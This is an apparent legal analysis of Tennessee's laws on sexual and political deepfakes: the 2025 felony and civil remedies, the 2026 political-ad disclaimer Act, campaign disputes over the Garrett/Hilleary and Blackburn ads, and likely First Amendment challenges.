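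The second is much easier to prove. Horwitz criticised unlawful exposure for not covering people who share images for amusement, money or gossip, since they may not intend to distress anybody. The 2025 felony can apply to all of them. It also covers sextortion, meaning threats to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or complies, even if the offender never publishes anything, whereas a civil claim requires an actual disclosure.

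The basic offence is a Class E felony. It becomes a Class C felony if the image could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence, or to affect the conduct of an administrative, legislative or judicial proceeding, "including the administration of an election". A fake meant to intimidate an election official or make a judge withdraw from a case would qualify. A fake meant only to turn voters against a candidate is more doubtful, because persuading voters is different from affecting how officials run the election. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

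RightsTech's *Deepfake Laws Bring Prosecution and Penalties, but Also Pushback* reported that sharing a sexual deepfake in Tennessee carries up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Those are the maximums for the Class C version of the crime, and only a defendant with a long criminal record could receive the full 15 years. The basic felony carries up to six years.

A disclaimer, such as a caption saying that the image is fake and the woman shown had nothing to do with it, is no defence to a lawsuit or a prosecution. The rule makes sense because a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

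### An example through both routes

Suppose a man uses an AI app to make a realistic nude video of a former colleague. He sells it to 20 people for $15 each and posts it in a group chat, with a caption admitting it is fake. She can prove $10,000 in lost wages and therapy bills, and a jury would value her distress at $40,000.

In a lawsuit, she would claim the fixed $150,000 instead of the $50,000 in actual damages. Adding his $300 in sales brings the total to $150,300, plus attorney's fees. She could also seek punitive damages, which Tennessee generally caps at $500,000 or twice the compensatory damages, whichever is greater. If he has no money, she may not be able to collect.

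In a criminal case, the prosecutor could argue that the defendant knew the video would hurt the victim, or at least ignored the risk. If the defendant has no criminal record, a Class E felony conviction carries a sentence of one to two years and a fine of up to $3,000, and the judge could order probation.

Now suppose that she is a county election administrator, and he threatens to release the video unless she rejects a batch of ballots. She has no claim for damages under the Act because he has not disclosed the video. But the prosecutor could charge the Class C felony, which carries a sentence of three to six years for a standard offender and a fine of up to $10,000.

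### Genuine images and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Victims do not always know whether an image is real, altered or wholly fake, so the law on genuine images matters too. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 586* (2025), by Senator Raumesh Akbari and Representative Jesse Chism, became Public Chapter 432. Under it, unlawful exposure applies even if the person distributing the image was not party to the original understanding that it would stay private. That removes a defence for someone in the position of the girlfriend in the Davidson County case. The law still requires an image that somebody photographed or recorded, so the change does not cover deepfakes.

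Until 2026, victims of unlawful exposure had no damages claim specific to that offense, so people in genuine images had a weaker remedy than people in fake ones. Representative Mary Littleton's HB 2012 and its companion, SB 2041, proposed one. The Senate bill became Public Chapter 712 and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2041* (2026). The law offers the same choice between actual damages and $150,000. The House version ties the claim to a violation of the unlawful exposure law, according to the summary in LegiList's *HB 2012* (2026), so a plaintiff would have to prove intent to cause distress.

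| | Fabricated or altered image | Genuine private image |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Preventing Deepfake Images Act, 39-17-1906 | Unlawful exposure, 39-17-318 |
| State of mind | Intent to harass or harm, or knowledge or reckless disregard of harm | Intent to cause emotional distress |
| Must the victim suffer distress? | No | Yes |
| Class | E felony, rising to C | A misdemeanor |
| Civil claim available from | 1 July 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

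Oddly, sharing a fake picture is a felony, but sharing a real one is usually a misdemeanor, so a defendant might benefit from claiming that the picture is real. Prosecutors can guard against this by charging both offences in the alternative. Secret recordings fall under a separate offence, unlawful photography. The legislature raised it to a felony in 2025 (Lynch, 2025, *Juvenile Law Update*).

### Getting the image removed

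The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 is the better tool for removing copies from the internet, which neither a damages award nor a conviction does. Platforms must remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, according to Recording Law's *Tennessee Deepfake Laws* (2026). Platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026. A valid request must identify the image, state in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication, and include a signature and contact details.

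The victim does not have to know who posted the image, which is the main advantage over a Tennessee lawsuit. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A new fake needs a new request, though, which could mean a lot of work. Smith logged 24 new accounts in one week and hundreds in all, according to CBS News' *Former TV meteorologist fights deepfakes after her image was doctored*.

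Knowingly publishing such an image is also a federal crime, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult, but that law gives victims no right to sue. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue for fixed damages of $150,000 or more. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not acted on it by June.

### Tennessee cases with adult victims

News outlets do not appear to have reported any lawsuit or prosecution under the 2025 Act involving an adult victim by early December 2026. Smith's case came too early for the Act, since the fake accounts began appearing in autumn 2024. Even for newer images, she would face the problem of identifying the people behind the accounts.

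The prominent adult cases concern real recordings. In November 2026 a Nashville judge ruled that a man who had secretly filmed more than a dozen women during sex could not receive judicial diversion, which can keep a conviction off a defendant's record (Gerst, 2026, *Matthew Vollmer is the face of unlawful recording*). The lack of deepfake cases is weak evidence of how common the images are, because the law is 17 months old and some victims may settle for getting the images taken down.

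### The free-speech objection

The Act restricts speech because of its content, and courts usually uphold such laws only if they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A defendant could attack the broad word "annoy", the lack of an exception for satire or matters of public concern, and the fact that a disclaimer does not help even when it prevents any deception. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a famous preacher because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact.

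In July 2025, three weeks after the Act took effect, the television comedy *South Park* broadcast a realistic AI-made nude of Donald Trump. The felony, read literally, could cover that broadcast because its makers presumably knew it might embarrass him, but a prosecution would almost certainly fail. The federal crime avoids this problem by excluding matters of public concern.

The state's best reply is that most sexual deepfakes have nothing to do with public debate. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent, even under the strictest constitutional test. The court relied partly on the privacy of a real image, which a fake lacks. But the person shown suffers much the same humiliation, and the requirement that a fake be realistic excludes much caricature.

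The Act should survive a constitutional challenge when the victim is a private person. A court is more likely to block its use against political satire than to strike down the whole law. The election provision is the most vulnerable part because it applies the heaviest penalty to images that may also be political speech.

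## Labelling deepfakes in political advertising and enforcing the rule

In Tennessee, a campaign advertisement may show an opponent doing something they never did, as long as it tells viewers that the footage is fake. The Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act introduced this rule on 1 July 2026. By the end of the month, three advertisements with unlabelled fake footage had appeared, two in a congressional primary and one in the race for governor.

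### The bills that failed in 2024

The simplest of the earlier proposals was SB 2386, by Senator Sara Kyle, with its companion HB 2501. Advertisements that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate, or ask for contributions, already have to say who paid for them, according to Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 2-19-120* (2026). Kyle's bill would have added the notice "This political communication was created with the assistance of artificial intelligence." The bill defined synthetic media as text, images, video or sound that AI had created or modified, even partially, according to the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee SB2386*. Read literally, that would include a radio script that a staff member had edited with a chatbot. The bill failed in a House subcommittee on 6 March 2024.

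The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2057*, by Senator Jeff Yarbro, and its companion HB 2185, by Representative Caleb Hemmer, went further by combining a disclaimer requirement for AI content with a ban on deceptive media in the 90 days before an election. The legislation would have covered federal elections and made a violation a Class C misdemeanor. HB 2185 failed in the House subcommittee on elections and campaign finance on 21 February 2024, according to BillTrack50's *HB2185* (2024).

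Two other bills that year covered more than elections. HB 2707, a broader labelling bill, also failed. Under HB 2340, using synthetic media to alter a person's appearance, actions or speech would in some cases have been a consumer protection violation. A subcommittee took the bill off its calendar on 19 March, according to LegiScan's *TN HB2340* (2024).

There was probably no bill on election deepfakes in 2025. LegiPlex's list of bills related to the 2026 Act includes only two deepfake bills from 2025, both versions of the Preventing Deepfake Images Act, but the list may be incomplete.

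### What the 2026 Act requires

The Act is Public Chapter 625. It had sponsors from both parties, and PRIA records votes of 91–0 in the House, with one member present but not voting, and 33–0 in the Senate. An advertisement needs a disclaimer if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a deepfake. McIsaac (2026), in *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513*, describes the test as whether someone used AI to manipulate the material and whether the result "realistically portrays" something that did not occur.
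2. The deepfake impersonates a candidate, or depicts the candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do.
3. The timing fits. Incumbents have protection all year. For other candidates, the rule applies only within 120 days of the start of voting in an election where they are on the ballot.

Summaries of the Act differ on whether the 120-day limit applies to incumbents. BillTrack50 applies it to every candidate, but PRIA and Recording Law confine it to non-incumbents. A campaign that wants to be safe should assume that the Act covers incumbents at all times.

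The Act prescribes the exact words of the disclaimer:

- Audio must open and close with "This communication contains fake content impersonating speech that did not occur".
- For video that fakes only the candidate's actions, "This communication contains fake content depicting actions that did not occur".
- For video that fakes both, "This communication contains fake content depicting actions and speech that did not occur".

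Labels on videos must stay on screen in large letters throughout. PRIA's summary gives no wording for a still image, so it is unclear what label a printed leaflet with a fake photograph would need.

Leaving out the disclaimer is a Class C misdemeanor, which carries up to 30 days in jail and a fine of up to $50. The candidate can also sue for damages and ask for a court order. PRIA says these claims fall under Tennessee's "deepfake remedies law", except for subsection (c), but does not identify that law. If it means the civil remedies in the Preventing Deepfake Images Act, the candidate might be able to claim the fixed $150,000 available there. Anyone planning a lawsuit should therefore first check the cross-reference in the chapter itself.

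Broadcasters, cable and satellite operators and streaming services are not liable for a deepfake that someone pays them to carry, unless they helped to create it. The House added that exemption on 9 March 2026, according to LegiList. Online hosts and internet providers have similar protection.

### The alternative that the legislature passed over

Representative Jason Powell, who co-sponsored the Act, also had his own bill. LegiList's *HB 2214* (2026) describes a ban on distributing a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the distributor knew, or should have known, that it deceptively depicted a candidate or party. The ban exempted material with a suitable disclosure, so the two measures were more similar in practice than they sound.

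| | 2026 Act | HB 2214 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections covered | Not specified | State and local |
| Intent to deceive or to injure a reputation | Not mentioned in PRIA's summary | Required |
| Satire and parody | No exemption mentioned in PRIA's summary | Exempt |
| Who could go to court | The candidate | The candidate or the party |
| Penalty | Class C misdemeanor and damages | Civil fine of up to $1,000, or up to $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years |

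HB 2214 came off the subcommittee's calendar on 10 March, the day after the House passed the Act. Its companion, SB 2321, got no further than referral to a Senate committee in February, according to LegiScan's *Tennessee SB2321* (2026). Powell's bill had stricter penalties, but its intent requirement and exemption for satire would have made it easier to defend in court.

### Garrett and Hilleary

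Johnny Garrett, a state representative, and Van Hilleary, a former congressman, were the frontrunners in the Republican primary for Tennessee's 6th Congressional District on 6 August 2026. Hilleary's campaign ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated Garrett shakes hands with drag queens, laughs with Nancy Pelosi and stands before a whiteboard reading "Systemic racism is real", according to WPLN's *Tennessee banned AI in political ads. Why candidates are using it anyway*. Garrett's campaign used AI in an advertisement showing Hilleary driving a campaign bus into a swamp. Neither advertisement disclosed that its footage was fake. Garrett had voted for the Act a few months earlier.

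Both campaigns argued that the Act does not apply to federal races, according to NewsChannel 5's *AI political ads draw scrutiny in the Tennessee 6th Congressional District race*. The Act has no provision on this. The 2024 Hemmer and Yarbro bill covered federal elections and Powell's bill left them out, but the legislature adopted neither approach.

Even if the Act covers congressional races, federal law might override it there. The Federal Election Campaign Act displaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office". Courts have often read that clause narrowly, as a rule about campaign finance, which has little to do with labelling fake footage. But the federal statute also sets its own disclaimer requirements for political advertising, so the campaigns could argue that Tennessee may not add another. That argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed.

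The more immediate reason neither man might face consequences is that nobody had tried to impose any. A spokesperson for Tennessee's Bureau of Ethics and Campaign Finance told WPLN that the bureau was not responsible for enforcement in this case. A voter had to complain to the local district attorney, or one candidate had to sue the other. WPLN found no record of a complaint in the district by late July. Each candidate also had a reason not to sue, because the other could bring the same claim in response.

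If a court reached the merits, Hilleary's advertisement would be harder to defend than Garrett's because it puts Garrett's recognisable face into ordinary scenes that a viewer could take for real footage. Garrett's advertisement shows Hilleary's face only as decoration on the bus, and few people would believe that a candidate had driven into a swamp. Garrett won the primary and then faced the Democrat Mike Croley, according to WPLN's *Van Hilleary*.

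### The "queen pharma mama" advertisement

The federal problem does not arise in the dispute over an ad attacking Marsha Blackburn, because she was running for governor. In July 2026 the American Exceptionalism Institute, a Virginia-based nonprofit, ran a television spoof of a drug commercial. According to Nashville Scene, it showed a woman resembling Blackburn partying with pharmaceutical executives, while a jingle included the claim that "we paid Senator Marsha Blackburn to pass our bill" and the nickname "queen pharma mama". The bill was a 2016 measure, which she had co-sponsored in Congress, that made it harder for federal drug agents to stop suspicious opioid shipments. Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026) put the group's spending on Nashville-area airtime at nearly $500,000.

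On 27 July Blackburn's lawyer, Brandon Smith, sent the group a letter accusing it of defamation and demanding that it withdraw the advertisement and confirm within 48 hours that it had done so. He told the group to disclose whether it had used AI, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Blackburn goes after dark-money group calling her ‘queen pharma mama’* (2026). The lawyers also wanted scripts, internal emails and any AI prompts, according to Tennessee Firefly's *Senator Blackburn Threatens Lawsuit Over Possible AI-Generated Attack Ad* (2026).

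By the next day, Comcast and Viamedia had stopped showing the advertisement, according to Blackburn's campaign. The Act did not require them to, because it exempts companies that are only paid to carry a deepfake. The accusation of defamation may have worried them more. Federal law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own advertisement, but not an outside group's, so a letter of this kind is much more likely to work against a group like the Institute than against a rival candidate.

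Blackburn's side also went to two public authorities:

- On 28 July her lawyer asked Stacey Edmonson, the district attorney for the 21st Judicial District, to find out who made the advertisement, obtain the production files and bring any charges that the evidence supported. Edmonson confirmed that her office had received the letter but gave no further details.
- Chip Buck, who had spoken for Blackburn at a campaign event but denied any connection with her campaign, filed a sworn complaint with the Tennessee Registry of Election Finance. It alleged that the group had not reported its spending, which state law requires above $5,000 when an advertisement names or shows a candidate close to an election. Stockard and Friedman (2026), in *Blackburn backer seeks investigation into dark-money ads against gubernatorial candidate*, report that Buck estimated the cost at more than $463,000.

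Buck's complaint also mentioned the undisclosed use of AI, according to Tennessee Lookout's *Stockard on the Stump* (2026). The Registry was probably the wrong body to handle that part, because it belongs to the same bureau that had said it was not responsible for enforcing the Act in the congressional race. The Registry planned to take up the complaint on 15 September, more than five weeks after the primary and too late to affect that vote.

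Reporters could not reach the group's officers, and its political action committee had formally closed more than a year earlier, according to WPLN's *Blackburn demands dark money group take down AI attack ad*. A candidate suing such a group under the Act would first have to find someone to serve with the papers.

The group would also have had a defence based on the advertisement's purpose. The advertisement did not mention the governor's race, but asked viewers to call Blackburn and tell her to stop "selling out Tennessee". Tennessee's older rule on "paid for by" notices covers only advertisements that expressly support or oppose a candidate or ask for money, and the Institute could argue that the new Act has the same limit. PRIA's summary mentions no such limit. It describes the Act as covering any communication that contains a deepfake of a candidate, and Blackburn was a candidate at the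 time.

### Whether an obvious parody is "realistic"

Axios called the image of Blackburn "obviously AI-generated", and WPLN called the advertisement a spoof. That is a problem for any prosecutor, because the Act covers only material that "realistically portrays" something that did not happen. The phrase has two plausible meanings.

"Realistic" could refer to how the picture looks. If the woman on screen looks like real footage of Marsha Blackburn, the portrayal is realistic even if the song is silly. The Act's supporters would prefer this reading because it is simple to apply and a campaign could not avoid the label by adding a joke.

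On another reading, a portrayal is realistic only if a reasonable person could think that the event took place. Nobody is likely to think that drug executives hired a band to sing about bribing a senator. Powell's bill had similar language, since one of its tests was whether the material appeared to a reasonable person to show a real individual doing something that did not occur.

The second reading is probably the better one for a criminal law. Courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and this reading makes a constitutional problem less likely. It would also give the Act something like the satire exemption that it seems to lack. But it would make Blackburn's case weak, because her strongest complaint is about the accusation of bribery, which comes from the lyrics. The Act would not have applied if the group had played the same song over genuine news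 photographs.

A label would not have solved her problem either, because it would have disclosed that the party was fake, which most viewers could see, without rebutting the accusation. Defamation law fits better, although a public figure has to prove that the group knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

### The case for and against the label

McIsaac, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the bill before the House elections subcommittee on 17 February 2026, but the subcommittee approved it 7–0 the same day. His first objection was that the label burdens political speech. The Supreme Court has accepted notices identifying who paid for an advertisement, but this one concerns the content of the message. That distinction is sound, because a campaign that must print "fake content" across its own advertisement gives up much more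 than one that names its donors.

He also argued that courts are badly placed to decide, in the middle of a campaign, whether someone used AI and whether the result is realistic. The Blackburn advertisement supports his argument, at least on realism. He proposed that candidates correct the record themselves instead. Blackburn did that, but Kent Syler, a political scientist at Middle Tennessee State University, told Stockard and Friedman that challenging the advertisement "risks bringing more attention to it".

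Finally, McIsaac argued that labels could make voters trust anything unlabelled, including ordinary lies. This claim is harder to assess because it depends on whether voters notice labels and draw conclusions when they are missing. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public that political advertisements usually do not change voters' minds about candidates, and he doubted that AI-specific laws make much difference. If he is right, both the danger McIsaac describes and the benefit of the Act are small.

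Supporters argue that voters cannot make an informed choice if they cannot tell real footage from fake. Burniston (2025) develops this argument most fully, calling for narrow labelling rules because deepfakes pose the clearest threat of confusion in political advertising. A label leaves the campaign free to run the footage, but the words "fake content" under the picture of Garrett and the drag queens tell voters something Garrett might not have the money to tell them. The case for a label seems strong for Hilleary's advertisement but weak for the swamp. Burniston also describes such rules as content-neutral, which would make them easier to defend in court, but judges have not agreed.

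### How the Act might fare in court

More than 30 states had some law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Federal judges have struck down the two laws that drew the most detailed court rulings.

California's AB 2839 restricted "materially deceptive" election content in the 120 days before an election and let anyone who received it sue. Satire was allowed if it carried a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez held that the law discriminated by content, so the state had to show that it was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the law restricted more speech than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that the law both censored and compelled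 speech. In an earlier ruling in the case, Mendez had objected that the required label could fill the whole screen of a parody video. Tennessee's requirement of large letters throughout a video is open to the same objection.

Mendez also struck down a California law that required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That ruling is less relevant to Tennessee because the state exempts online hosts.

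Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate's reputation or prospects, unless the media carried a disclaimer. A satirical website challenged the law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), and Judge Shanlyn Park held it unconstitutional on 30 January. She also permanently barred its enforcement, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026). She wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke" (quoted in The Federalist, *In a big win for free speech judge blocks Hawaii law*, 2026).

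Both of these laws let people publish a deepfake with a label, and the judges still objected to the label. Tennessee's disclaimer rule is on firmer ground than an outright ban, as Recording Law suggests, but that does not set it apart from these laws. Tennessee's Act is narrower in some ways. It covers only advertisements that depict candidates, lets only the candidate sue, and does not require anyone to guess whether a video might harm someone's "electoral prospects". It is broader in two respects, since it protects incumbents all year and has no clear exemption for satire.

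Montana's *SB 25* (2025) is a closer comparison because it requires a disclaimer and exempts satire. It applies for 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, is challenging the law after sending out campaign material that showed three candidates holding pride flags, and a federal judge in Billings heard arguments on 21 August 2026, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). A decision against Montana would be a bad sign for Tennessee's Act, which has fewer safeguards.

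None of these rulings binds a court in Tennessee, but the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016) binds federal trial courts there. It struck down Ohio's ban on knowingly false statements about candidates, partly because the ban covered trivial falsehoods and companies that merely carried the message. Tennessee has addressed the problem with carriers but not the one with trivial falsehoods, so a harmless fake of a candidate juggling would need the same label as a fake confession. The Act does at least treat flattering and hostile deepfakes alike. Tennessee's older law against publishing false campaign literature punishes only attacks on candidates, and Horwitz Law's *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment Memorandum in Support and SUMF* (2020) challenged that law for this reason.

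The Act would probably lose if a prosecutor used it against an obvious parody. It has a better chance against a believable fake like the one of Garrett, especially if the court reads "realistically" to mean that viewers could be fooled. Challengers who want the Act blocked before an election could fail if they delay. In February 2026 a federal appeals court left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force during a lawsuit because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).
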